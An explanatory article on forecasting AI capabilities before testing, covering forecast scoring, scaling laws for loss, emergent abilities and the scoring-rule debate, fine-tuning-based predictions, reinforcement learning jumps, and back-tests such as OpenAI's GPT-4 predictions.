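# How accurately AI capabilities are predicted before a model is tested

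## What a prediction made before evaluation is, and how it is scored

A pre-evaluation prediction is a recorded statement of what an artificial intelligence (AI) model will score on a test, or will be able to do, made before anyone measures it. AI developers make these predictions when they plan safety work, and outside testers and forecasters make them too, sometimes for governments or tournaments. The predictions are about capability, which is what a model can do when people prompt and equip it properly, whether or not it usually does it. An evaluation is a test or set of tests that measures a capability. Lead time is the interval between a prediction and the measurement that shows whether it was right.

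Predictions are made anywhere from years to days before a model is tested. Predicting is much easier for a developer who has already seen a model's results on forty tests than for one whose model does not exist yet.

### How a frontier model comes to be tested

Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their day, go through two broad stages of training. In pretraining, the model learns to continue text from a large collection. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (one model under two sets of safeguards) lists public internet material, private datasets and synthetic data from other models as sources. Post-training turns this text predictor into an assistant. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) describes a typical mixture of supervised fine-tuning, where the model learns from example answers, and reinforcement learning, where training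 strengthens behaviour that earns a reward.

Developers test models before training ends, using snapshots, which are copies of the model saved during training. Anthropic tests several snapshots, then judges the model's risk from the version it intends to release and the trend across earlier ones. xAI also ran safety tests throughout training and gave outside evaluators an early snapshot.

The testers' setup can change the result substantially. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the routine at METR, a research organisation that measures how much AI systems can do on their own. Staff connect the model to a scaffold, which is software that gives the model tools and runs it step by step. They try it on a small set of practice tasks and fix failures unrelated to ability. Then they run it six times on every task in a larger set, about 1,000 runs, and check the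 runs for cheating. This usually takes at least one to two weeks. Safety training can also lower scores, because a model that refuses a question about viruses scores nothing on it even if it could have answered correctly. Anthropic therefore took several of its biology scores from an earlier "helpful-only" snapshot, a version without safeguards.

So "the model will score 60%" is not yet a prediction that anyone can check. Which snapshot, with what tools, and how many attempts?

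### Four kinds of prediction

Before training, a forecaster knows how earlier models performed with less computing power and data, and perhaps how much of each the new run will use. A developer can put these into a scaling law, a fitted formula linking a model's performance to its size, data or training compute. People who don't know the planned amounts can still extend a trend from past results. The European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a voluntary way to show compliance with the EU's AI Act, requires companies that sign it to make predictions this early. They must estimate when they expect to have a model that exceeds the highest tier of systemic risk their existing models have reached. They may give time ranges or probability distributions, and may draw on surveys and pooled forecasts, but they must state their assumptions and uncertainties.

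During training, the developer can collect evidence about the model itself and extrapolate from early snapshots to the finished version. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* has signatories run light tests at set trigger points, such as a given amount of training compute, which provide more data for this extrapolation. Individual skills are harder to predict this way than overall progress because some of them, called emergent abilities, stay near chance level in smaller models and then appear in larger ones without a visible gradual rise.

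Predictions made after training but before any test come mostly from outsiders, because the developer's staff test snapshots of the model throughout training. An outside forecaster may know a model's name, maker and release date but none of its scores. The kind of prediction therefore depends on who makes it as well as when. Comparisons between developers and outsiders should state this difference, because otherwise the developer will seem more skilled at forecasting than it is.

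The last kind of prediction is made after some tests but before the one whose result is being predicted. METR's assessment of Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic reprinted, drew mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, along with a few tests of METR's own. METR concluded from this that the model was probably unable to automate frontier research projects spanning several weeks, which it had not tested directly. Similarly, on August 7, 2026, after a few days of internal tests on its coming model Astra, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the most serious level of hacking ability in its safety policy. After further tests, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed on September 1, 25 days after the announcement, that the model had reached that level.

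### The scales

Most predictions concern a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that people use to compare models. *AI Measurement Science*, from a laboratory at Stanford, describes benchmarks as de facto measuring instruments and criticizes their designers for often skipping the formal work on validity and reliability that other sciences expect. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, finds that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, meaning that models score so high that the test no longer separates them. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of writing attacks on known software flaws. OpenAI was also worried about contamination, the possibility that the test material was in the model's training data, so it built a new version from 20 more recent flaws.

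The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is meant to get around saturation. It combines 41 benchmarks, by Epoch AI's count, into one scale, estimating each benchmark's difficulty from models tested on more than one. Epoch AI set the arbitrary units by placing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. It rates a model only if it has at least four benchmark results, and warns that old values shift slightly when new data come in. A ten-point difference should mean the same anywhere on the scale. Epoch AI also publishes a curve for each benchmark that converts an ECI value into an expected score, so the index can be used to forecast results as well as summarize them.

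Anthropic computes its own version, the AECI, from internal benchmark results, and its scores are not directly comparable with the original's. Anthropic puts Mythos 5.1 at 161.98 (95% interval 158.20 to 169.00) and its predecessor, Claude Opus 5, at 160.73 (157.35 to 167.11). These intervals overlap so much that the scores would hardly settle whether a prediction that the newer model would score higher was correct.

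METR's time horizon measures ability by the length of tasks. A 50% time horizon of two hours means that the model has an even chance on tasks that take a human expert two hours; it does not mean that the model works for two hours. METR fits a curve to each model's successes and failures. In the formula that METR gives, which one can rearrange a little, the chance of success on a task of human length $t$ is

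$$p = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where $h$ is the 50% time horizon and $\beta$ sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the length at which $p$ reaches 0.8. With $h$ at four hours and $\beta$ at 1, it comes to one hour. The tasks are mostly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and they are tidier than real jobs, so an eight-hour horizon does not mean that the model can do an employee's working day.

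A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer's policy requires stronger safeguards. Developers usually define these thresholds in words. OpenAI counts a model as Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human intervention, or can plan and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets given only a high-level goal. A model reaches Anthropic's CB-1 threshold for chemical and biological weapons if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use such a weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the scarce experts whom a well-funded team would need to develop a new one.

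Wording like this leaves a lot to judgement. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two virology tasks where Anthropic treats anything over 0.80 as notable, yet the company wrote only that the model's abilities "may cross" CB-1. Scoring a forecast of the probability that the model would cross CB-1 would therefore depend on a committee's opinion as much as on a measurement.

### Scoring a prediction

In an invented example, a benchmark has 200 programming tasks, and the best model today scores 40%. The best score has been rising by three percentage points a month. A forecaster predicts that a new model, due for testing in six months, will score 52%. The forecaster's 80% range is 46% to 60%, with a 10% chance of a score below it and a 10% chance of a score above it. When tested, the model scores 64%.

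The forecast was 12 points too low, or four months of progress on a benchmark where scores rise three points a month. The error in months is often more useful, because 12 points may take years on a slow benchmark and a few weeks on a fast one. To judge whether a four-month error is good or bad, one can compare it with the errors of two simple baselines. "No change" predicts that the new model will match the old model's score, and "the trend continues" adds six months of progress, or 18 points, to that score.

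| Prediction | Predicted score | Error in points | Error in months of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 40% | 24 too low | 8 |
| Forecaster | 52% | 12 too low | 4 |
| The trend continues | 58% | 6 too low | 2 |

The forecaster's error was half that of predicting no change, but larger than that of extending the past trend in a straight line. Reporting only the first comparison would hide this embarrassing result.

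The result fell outside the forecast's 80% range, but such a range is supposed to miss one time in five, so a single miss is weak evidence of poor forecasting. Calibration is the agreement between stated ranges or probabilities and how often the outcomes fall within them, and it can only be judged over many forecasts. If this person had made 20 such forecasts, about 16 of the ranges should have contained the result. If the forecasts were independent, a well-calibrated forecaster would get nine or fewer less than one time in a thousand. Forecasts for 20 benchmarks on the same model are far from independent, because a model that is stronger than expected tends to beat the forecast on most of them at once.

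A forecast can also be scored by how much probability it gave to what happened. Here the forecaster gave a 10% chance to a score above 60%, and the model scored above 60%. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting 1 for yes and 0 for no, so lower is better. This forecaster gets 0.81, while a forecast of 50% would get 0.25. The logarithmic score, which takes the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, is harsher on confident mistakes. A forecast of 0% for something that then happens gets an infinite penalty, which no other forecasts can offset.

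None of these methods can score a statement that doesn't include a number. OpenAI's statement "We cannot rule out Critical capability," for example, would have been true whatever the later tests on Astra showed. It was a sensible reason to take precautions, but it can't be judged right or wrong as a forecast.

Real outcomes are also less certain than the 64% above. Even that score would typically shift by about three points on a different set of 200 similar tasks, so a two-point error in a forecast could be due to chance. Time horizons are less certain still. METR's confidence intervals often stretch a factor of two in both directions, and in March 2026 it corrected a modelling mistake that had inflated recent models' 50% horizons, which lowered some by up to 20%. Its estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, was 11 hours 59 minutes on all tasks and 7 hours 11 minutes on the private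 ones alone. A forecast of eight hours would have been much too low on the first figure and slightly too high on the second. METR calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

The size of a forecast error in months depends on the assumed pace of progress. Suppose a model is forecast to reach a time horizon of four hours and reaches eight. Under METR's old estimate that horizons doubled every seven months, the forecast was seven months behind. *METR Time Horizons*, a post on the forum LessWrong, puts the recent pace at about tenfold a year, which makes the same error less than four months. The ECI can serve as a rough cross-check, because Epoch AI found when it launched the index that about five points corresponded to one doubling of the time horizon.

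Saturation can also make forecasters look better than they are, because near the top of a test almost everyone predicts 95% and is nearly right. *A benchmark is a sensor* illustrates the effect of saturation with a simple model that infers a system's ECI from a single benchmark score. One score gave an ECI of 161.6 ± 0.75, while a hypothetical score of 95%, close to the ceiling, gave 176 ± 4, an uncertainty about five times as wide.

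### Surprise, and which way the error runs

People in the field often say that a model surprised them, but this is weak evidence about how predictable models are unless they wrote down an expectation first. People tend to misremember what they expected once they know the result, and they rarely write about tests that came out roughly as expected, so a collection of surprises doesn't show what share of results were surprising. It also matters whether the surprised person had been following the trend. A published trend line is better evidence because readers can measure how far a new result falls from it. Anthropic fits one to the AECI scores of its leading models from before Claude Mythos Preview, which was released in April 2026. It reports that Mythos 5.1 is about as far above the line as the company's other recent models of that class.

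For safety, whether a forecast is too high or too low matters as much as the size of its error. Suppose the developer's policy in the invented example requires stronger safeguards at a score of 60%. The forecaster predicted 52% and put the chance of reaching 60% at 10%. The company relied on that forecast and put the model into use without the safeguards, although its score was 64%. If the forecast had been 64% and the result 52%, the error would still have been 12 points and four months, but the company would have built safeguards it did not yet need.

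That second mistake has drawbacks. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened protections, and it warned that the extra checks would sometimes stop legitimate work, including defending computer systems. Anthropic also accepts that its filters on Fable 5.1 will block some harmless requests, and it treats several models as having CB-1 abilities without being sure that they do. Both companies choose to err high, which seems right where an unguarded ability could do catastrophic harm. A forecaster whose errors average out to zero may still be no use to them if the underestimates fall on the dangerous abilities.

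Predictions could also be used in a safety case, which *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl et al., 2024) defines as a report that explains, with reasons and evidence, why a system is safe enough for a stated use. The aviation and nuclear industries already rely on such reports. According to AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, a safety case needs a precise claim about what "safe" means, evidence, and reasoning that connects the two. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans et al., 2024) sketches one for the claim that a model is too weak to add much to the risk of cyberattacks. For this kind of claim, underestimating the model's capabilities would do the most damage.

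## Why overall training progress is predictable and single skills often are not

Developers can forecast how a model will perform before training it by training smaller models and extending the trend. This works very well for training loss, which measures how well a model predicts text, and much less well for the test scores people usually care about.

Language models handle text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, the model gives a probability to every possible next token. The loss is the average, over many tokens, of minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The loss would be 2.3 if that probability were always 0.1, 0.69 if it were always 0.5, and zero if it were always 1.

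### The power law for loss

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) reported that loss falls along a power law as developers add data, computing power or parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatment of deep-learning theory, gives the basic form:

$$L(C) = L_{\infty} + A\,C^{-\alpha}$$

Here $C$ is the training compute (or the amount of data, or the model's size), $L_{\infty}$ is a floor that exists because some of any text is unpredictable, and $A$ and $\alpha$ are positive constants that come from fitting the formula to real training runs. Subtracting the floor and taking logarithms gives

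$$\log(L(C) - L_{\infty}) = \log A - \alpha \log C,$$

which is a straight line with slope $-\alpha$. A developer can train a handful of small models, fit the line and read off the loss of a large one. The exponent is usually small. With an $\alpha$ of 0.1, an invented but convenient value, ten times the compute removes about a fifth of the loss above the floor, and halving it takes a thousandfold increase.

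The line is fairly safe to extend because the loss averages over so many tokens that a sudden gain in one skill hardly moves it. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez et al., 2022) compares this with the weather, which is harder to predict for a given day than as a seasonal average. The loss also reflects small improvements. It falls if the probability of the right token rises from 1% to 2%, even though the model would still nearly always pick something else. And the trend has held over more than seven orders of magnitude, according to *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay et al., 2022), so a forecast for a model with ten times the compute extends the line by only about a seventh.

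The power law is an empirical fit, not a theorem. Slopes differ between training regimes, and gains shrink if a developer increases compute without enough data to match. But *Scaling Beyond Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) again found approximate power laws for the usual kind of language model, which writes text one token at a time.

A model's average loss does not determine its score on a particular task. Three-digit sums make up a tiny share of the training text, so a model can get far better at them with no visible change in the average. The average could also fall without any improvement at sums, because the model got better at something else.

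### Two curves from 2022

Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic used GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 family of models, as one example. Every version with fewer than 6 billion parameters got under 1% of three-digit additions right. The 13-billion-parameter version got 8% right, and the 175-billion-parameter version got 80%. Someone who tested only the small versions would have had no trend to extend. DeepMind's Gopher models showed a similar pattern on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, where random guessing scores 25%. Versions with fewer than 6 billion parameters stayed below 30%, and the 280-billion-parameter version reached 60%.

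Wei and colleagues gave such skills their usual name, emergent abilities. They collected dozens of cases and noted the compute at which each skill appeared. The same skill could appear at quite different sizes in different model families, so the threshold for one family is a poor guide to another. Accuracy on addition, for example, rose sharply at 13 billion parameters in GPT-3 but at 68 billion in Google's LaMDA.

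One instructive case is Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 scored no better than chance on it when given one worked example. Its developers suggested that the model's architecture or training objective might be the reason, and proposed training a model of similar size that reads text in both directions. Google's PaLM kept the one-directional design, and its score jumped well above chance between 62 billion and 540 billion parameters. GPT-3's developers had underestimated how much scale alone could improve the score.

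### How a scoring rule can create a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo's 2023 paper *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* traced many of these jumps to the way people score answers. Suppose a ten-token answer earns a point only if every token is right. If each token is right with probability $p$, independently of the others, the whole answer is right with probability $p^{10}$.

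| Chance that each token is right | Average number right out of ten | Fully correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.7 | 7 | 2.8% |
| 0.8 | 8 | 11% |
| 0.9 | 9 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 9.5 | 60% |
| 0.99 | 9.9 | 90% |

Raising per-token accuracy from 0.5 to 0.7 adds an average of two correct tokens to a ten-token answer, but adds less than three points to the test score if all ten tokens must be right. Raising it from 0.7 to 0.9 adds another two tokens and 32 points. The same effect occurs when the loss falls along a power law. If the loss on each token is $\ell$, the chance of a right token is $e^{-\ell}$ and the chance of ten in a row is $e^{-10\ell}$, so a gradual fall in the loss produces a steep rise in the score.

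Small tests make the curve look even steeper. On a 200-question test, a model with a 0.5 chance of getting each token right would get no answer fully right, and so score zero, about four times in five. Testing few models also leaves few points on the curve. Only four sizes of GPT-3 were publicly available when Schaeffer and colleagues ran their tests, with none between 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters.

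"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether sudden jumps in skill come from all-or-nothing scoring, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When exact matching was replaced with a count of the tokens one would have to add, delete or change to correct each answer, the same answers showed steady improvement instead of a jump. With exact matching and many more test questions, even the small models scored above chance.

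Schaeffer and colleagues also found that more than 92% of the emergent abilities others had reported on BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tasks, appeared under two scoring rules, exact matching and all-or-nothing multiple choice. This would be weaker evidence if those rules were also used to score most of the tasks. Their image experiments provide stronger evidence, because they took small image-recognition networks that improved smoothly and made an ability seem to appear suddenly by awarding a point only when the network classified several images in a row correctly.

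Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledged that the independence assumption is false, and they did not claim that every jump is an illusion. Wei and colleagues had already seen part of the effect in 2022, when they found that small models' loss on the right answer improved on six BIG-Bench tasks while their accuracy stayed near chance. They added that this did not help predict the model size at which accuracy would rise sharply.

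### Why the harsh score still matters

For many purposes, the all-or-nothing score is what matters. A sum with one wrong digit is wrong, and a cyberattack that fails at the last step does not gain access, which is relevant to the cyber abilities of 2026 models. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) makes this point about practical and policy decisions generally.

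Converting a forecast of the smooth quantity into a score magnifies the forecast's errors. If the forecast per-token chance of being correct is 0.90, and it could be off by 0.05 in either direction, the model could get anywhere from 20% to 60% of ten-token answers right. For 100-token answers, a per-token chance of 0.95 gives 0.6% and 0.99 gives 37%. So even if the mirage explanation were always right, a forecaster could be badly wrong about the score that a developer's safety policy uses.

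### Jumps that survive a smoother score

Some jumps also remain under more lenient scoring rules. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained more than 30 models, from 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text and tested them on 12 datasets. On eight, scores rose steadily as the loss fell. On the other four (MMLU, a Chinese exam, and a set of school mathematics problems in two languages), scores were no better than guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, then began to climb. Models of different sizes with the same loss scored about the same.

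Du and colleagues still found the threshold on both exams when they replaced accuracy with the probability that the model gave to the correct option. They also found it with the Brier score, which improved somewhat before the threshold, though they did not consider this clear progress on the task. The threshold of 2.2 applies to their own text mixture, so a developer using other data would have to find a new one.

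The skill a model acquires at such a threshold may be simple. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) attributes the jump on MMLU to learning to answer in the multiple-choice format. If so, the change in the model is real, but it doesn't show a sudden grasp of law and history. Better prompting might have shown earlier what the model knew.

Zhao and colleagues also tested how much results depend on the random seed, which sets a model's starting weights and the order of its training data. They trained 200 small models at each size on sums up to 35 digits long, changing only the seed, and tested them on 40-digit sums. At many sizes, the runs split into a group that failed and a group that succeeded. As the models grew, the share of successful runs rose gradually, while the most common result jumped. Developers usually train only one model at each size, so they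 could see a smooth curve or a sudden leap depending on the seeds.

Zhao and colleagues also found this split when they took 80 copies of the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, reset their final layers to random values, and trained the copies further. Some copies scored near zero on MMLU and others scored 25% or above. All the copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter version scored around 25% or above. The smaller copies still fell into separate groups when scored by their loss on the answers, but their ordinary training losses were spread smoothly around a single peak. On this view, a good forecast gives both the chance that the model will acquire the skill at all and the score it will get if it does.

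Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, looked inside models for the cause. Attention lets a model draw on particular earlier words when it predicts the next one. They studied Pythia models with 14 million to 410 million parameters, using ten random seeds at each size. In one task, continuing a repeated sequence of numbers, some of the smallest models never succeeded, while all ten succeeded at 160 million and at 410 million parameters. The skill appeared abruptly, at different times in different runs, and earlier on average in larger models.

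Each jump coincided with the model learning which parts of the input to attend to. When Baherwani and colleagues copied the attention patterns from just after the jump into the snapshot from just before it, the earlier snapshot could largely do the task. That is good evidence of a real internal change. But all these models are tiny by current standards, and nobody can afford to train a frontier model 200 times to see whether its runs split the same way.

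The dispute has narrowed, but a 2025 survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, still describes these abilities as hard to predict from smaller models.

### The wrong options matter too

Scores on multiple-choice tests are also hard to predict because they depend on the probability a model gives to each wrong option as well as the right one, as *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) explains. Suppose a model gives the correct option a probability of 0.4 on a question with four options. If it spreads the other 0.6 evenly, each wrong option gets 0.2 and the model answers correctly. If it gives one wrong option 0.5, it answers incorrectly, even though the correct option still has a probability of 0.4.

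Researchers tested how the choice of score affects predictability, using five families of openly available models and twelve benchmarks. For each question, they calculated how closely the score tracked training compute across a family of models. On ARC Challenge, a science exam, the logarithm of the probability on the correct option had a correlation above 0.75 with compute for about 90% of questions. When they divided that probability by the total on all the available options, only about 40% of questions had a correlation that high. The share was lower still when they scored accuracy.

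The Brier score did not fix this, because it also depends on the probabilities of the wrong options. This counts against the 2023 advice to use smoother scores, which came from a paper that also had Schaeffer as lead author. Averaging over many questions doesn't help much either. The effect of moving probability between two wrong options depends on whether either was close to beating the right one, so the shifts don't cancel out.

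The probabilities on right and wrong options tend to rise together as compute grows, though they varied by several orders of magnitude in the study by Schaeffer and colleagues. They suggested that one might fit a separate trend for every wrong option on every question, but did not show that this works. Their study also measured correlation rather than forecast error, which the next section covers.

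### Forecasting a jump by fine-tuning

If every existing model scores at chance on a test, there is no curve to extend. Snell and colleagues found a way to get one. Fine-tuning on examples of the task makes a skill appear in weaker models than prompting alone does, and more examples make it appear in weaker models still. They fine-tuned snapshots of a small model on different numbers of examples $D$, and found for each number the loss $E$ at which performance began to rise. They then fitted the curve

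$$E(D) = k\,(\log D)^{\alpha} + C$$

and followed it back to the handful of examples that fit in a prompt, where the model gets no fine-tuning at all. The value of $E$ there is the predicted loss at which an ordinary model will acquire the skill. Here $k$, $\alpha$ and $C$ are fitted constants with no connection to those in the loss law.

They fitted the method only to snapshots of the 3-billion-parameter OpenLLaMA model and tested it on the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions. On all four tests, the point prediction was within 0.1 of the true loss. They then discarded the stronger snapshots to see how early the method would still work.

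| Test | How much more compute the skill needed than the models used to predict it |
|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 4.3 times |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 3.9 times |
| CoLA (grammatical sentences) | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning) | 1.9 times |

These are good results for a problem that had no method before, but the predictions extend only a short way ahead. PaLM succeeded at Word in Context with about eight times as much compute as GPT-3, which is roughly twice the longest lead in the table. On GSM8K, one prediction failed between two that succeeded. Snell and colleagues compare their results with the thousandfold lead that OpenAI reported for GPT-4, which was for skills that were already improving.

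The margin of 0.1 in loss can also correspond to a large error in model size. In a separate trial on APPS, a hard programming test, Snell and colleagues predicted that the skill would appear at a loss 0.15 below that of Meta's 70-billion-parameter LLaMA 2. They estimated that reaching this loss would take a model of about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. At that scale, an error of 0.1 in the loss would make the predicted model two or three times too big or too small. The same error would matter less among the OpenLLaMA models, because loss falls faster with size when models are small.

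Nobody has checked the APPS forecast, and doing so would require a larger model trained on LLaMA 2's data. Snell and colleagues also did not know why fine-tuning makes skills appear in smaller models. It might speed up a change that would happen anyway, or it might bring out a capability the smaller model already had, which a test with ordinary prompts would have missed.

### Reinforcement learning brings its own jumps

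Most of this work concerns pretraining. Developers now also use large amounts of reinforcement learning, in which the model practises on problems for a reward. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) found that average pass rates follow an S-shaped curve instead of a power law:

$$\frac{R(C) - R_0}{A - R_0} = \frac{C^{B}}{C^{B} + C_{\text{mid}}^{B}}$$

The pass rate $R$ starts at $R_0$ and levels off at $A$, so the left side is the share of the possible gain that training has achieved so far. $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute that brings half of the total gain, and $B$ sets the steepness. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compared this curve with a simpler one that rises linearly with the logarithm of compute. Both fitted the existing data almost perfectly. Their forecasts were reliable up to about twice the compute for mathematics and for average scores, and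 less so for coding and planning. This is a very short range compared with the pretraining law's. The pass rate also tends to level off only late in training, so a developer who stops early has little evidence about where the ceiling is.

Performance on a single family of problems can change much more abruptly than average performance. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) describes a 4-billion-parameter model that made little visible progress on a set of programming puzzles for a long stretch, then improved rapidly. The same happened on a task of writing simulations of bouncing balls, and with a different 14-billion-parameter model. With continued training on the puzzles, the first model's performance eventually collapsed.

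*On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) proves that, in a simplified setting, problems with longer chains of reasoning should produce long plateaus followed by rapid mastery. Until the model can reliably produce a correct chain, nearly all its rewards come from lucky guesses, from which it learns almost nothing. By the same arithmetic as in the ten-token table, a model with a 50% chance of getting each of ten steps right would complete the chain about once in a thousand attempts.

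The mirage explanation is weaker for reinforcement learning, because the model often learns from all-or-nothing scoring. In pretraining, researchers apply that scoring only to the finished model. When the model has trained on it, giving partial credit afterwards can't undo the delay in learning that it caused.

Reinforcement learning may have no general scaling law. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) fitted scaling laws to agents in Craftax, a game environment. The fitted laws were accurate, but the best performance for a given amount of compute did not follow one straight line throughout training. The study uses this result to argue against scaling laws for arbitrary reinforcement learning environments. One difficulty is that an agent's behaviour determines what it learns from, and that behaviour keeps changing.

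### What theory can say in advance

Before a model is trained, a forecaster can identify many of the tests whose scores are likely to jump. Jumps are especially likely on tests that need long answers with every step right, particularly if the tests have few questions and current models score near zero. They are also especially likely on tests with an unfamiliar answer format, and in skills that the developer will train with a reward only for complete success. Averages over many tasks and scores on tests that give partial credit should change more smoothly.

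Even this sorting is imperfect. Du and colleagues found that scores improved steadily on RACE, a reading-comprehension exam, but only past a threshold on MMLU, although both exams are multiple-choice and use similar prompts. They attribute the difference to difficulty, which is easier to judge after the models have been tested.

The timing is much harder to predict. It can depend on the training data, the model family and the random seed, and the best forecasts so far extend to only a few times the compute of the models they start from. A score of zero is weak evidence of how far away a skill is. In the ten-token example, a model with a per-token chance of 0.3 and one with a chance of 0.5 would both usually score zero on 200 questions, though the second is much closer to passing. A developer can tell them apart by measuring the probability of each token, or by fine-tuning.

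Both methods need an existing test. Ganguli and colleagues pointed out that people can ask these models almost anything, so a whole area of competence may go unnoticed until someone happens to type the right input.

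## Back-tests: predicting a large model's scores from smaller or earlier models

A back-test checks a prediction method against existing results that the forecaster withheld while fitting it. Most evidence on whether small models can predict a large model's scores comes from back-tests, because few developers record a forecast, train the large model and then publish the forecast alongside the actual scores. OpenAI did part of this for GPT-4 in 2023.

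The method usually has five steps:

1. Train several small models with the recipe planned for the large one, or collect results for models that other people have trained.
2. Fit a curve that links the models' loss to their training compute.
3. Fit a second curve that links loss to the score on a test. It is usually S-shaped, because scores start near chance and flatten out near the top.
4. Put the large model's compute into the first curve to get its loss, then put that loss into the second curve to get its score.
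5. Compare this with the score that the large model actually gets.

Some researchers fit scores directly to compute, without first predicting the loss. Researchers running a back-test can look up the large model's score at any time, whereas in a true forecast nobody knows it until the model is tested. They may also try several kinds of curve before choosing one.

### OpenAI's predictions for GPT-4

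One of the two predictions described in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) was of the model's final loss on code from OpenAI's own codebase that was not in the training data. OpenAI fitted a power law with a floor, like the one in the previous section, to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It made the prediction shortly after GPT-4's training began, without using any partial results, and the final loss fell on the fitted line.

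The other prediction was for HumanEval, a set of short Python programming problems. Here OpenAI used models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and registered its predictions before training ended. It worked with the pass rate, which is the share of a model's attempts at a problem that succeed, and fitted

$$-\mathbb{E}\left[\log(\text{pass rate})\right] = \alpha\, C^{-k}$$

where the average runs over a group of problems, $C$ is compute, and $\alpha$ and $k$ are positive constants. The exponent $k$ matters a great deal over such a long range. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a small model has a typical pass rate of 10%. For a model with a thousand times the compute, a $k$ of 0.20 predicts a pass rate of 56%. A $k$ of 0.15 predicts 44%, and 0.25 predicts 66%.

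OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models did on them. It published a chart for the third-easiest group, where the prediction was very accurate. It reported that its predictions for the other five groups were almost as accurate. The main exception was the easiest group, where GPT-4 did worse than predicted.

This is impressive over a thousandfold range, but it is hard to turn into an error figure. The GPT-4 report gives no advance prediction of the model's 67.0% score on HumanEval as a whole, where GPT-3.5 scored 48.1%. It also gives none for the result that drew the most attention, a simulated bar exam on which GPT-4 placed around the top 10% of test takers and GPT-3.5 in the bottom 10%. *Beyond Scaling* (2025) points out that the report doesn't explain the prediction method in detail. OpenAI also kept the model's size and compute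 secret, so outsiders can't repeat the fit.

OpenAI also described a trend that reversed. The Inverse Scaling Prize was a contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse. One such task, Hindsight Neglect, asks whether a bet was worth taking given the odds, regardless of its outcome. Accuracy fell with size among OpenAI's smaller models, so extrapolating would have predicted a further drop for GPT-4, but GPT-4 did much better than any of them.

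OpenAI said that accurately predicting future capabilities is important for safety. It planned to register forecasts for various capabilities before large training runs, and hoped this would become a common goal in the field.

### Averages are easier than single tests

A few months later, Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2023) tried the method on other developers' models. The data covered 11 model architectures at 36 sizes, spanning a hundred-thousandfold range of compute. Epoch AI used a scaling law to convert each model's size and training data into an equivalent amount of compute, so that it could compare models with different ratios of size to data. It then fitted S-curves relating this compute to the weaker models' overall scores on BIG-Bench and MMLU, and used the curves to predict the stronger models' scores.

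The average error was 6 percentage points for predictions across a tenfold increase in compute, and it grew with longer extrapolations. If every model in the fit scored poorly, the curve was of little use for predicting larger models' scores.

Individual BIG-Bench tasks were harder to predict. Epoch AI could predict more than half of them with an error below 10%, but its predictions for some were much further off, especially for tasks scored by multiple choice. The predictions still beat a baseline that used each task's average score, though that baseline is easy to beat when models are steadily improving.

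In *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024) used smaller models to predict the results of a model with 6.9 billion parameters. Here too, the predictions were accurate for the average over a set of tests, where errors in opposite directions can cancel, but much noisier for individual tests.

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, examined the curve for each of the 46 tasks in that study. Scores improved in the smooth way that the fitted formulas assume on only 18 of them (39%). On the other 28, scores fell with scale, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, bounced around or showed no trend. This count doesn't measure forecast error, and a forecaster may still get within a few points on a noisy task. But it suggests that a good average error can depend on a minority of tasks.

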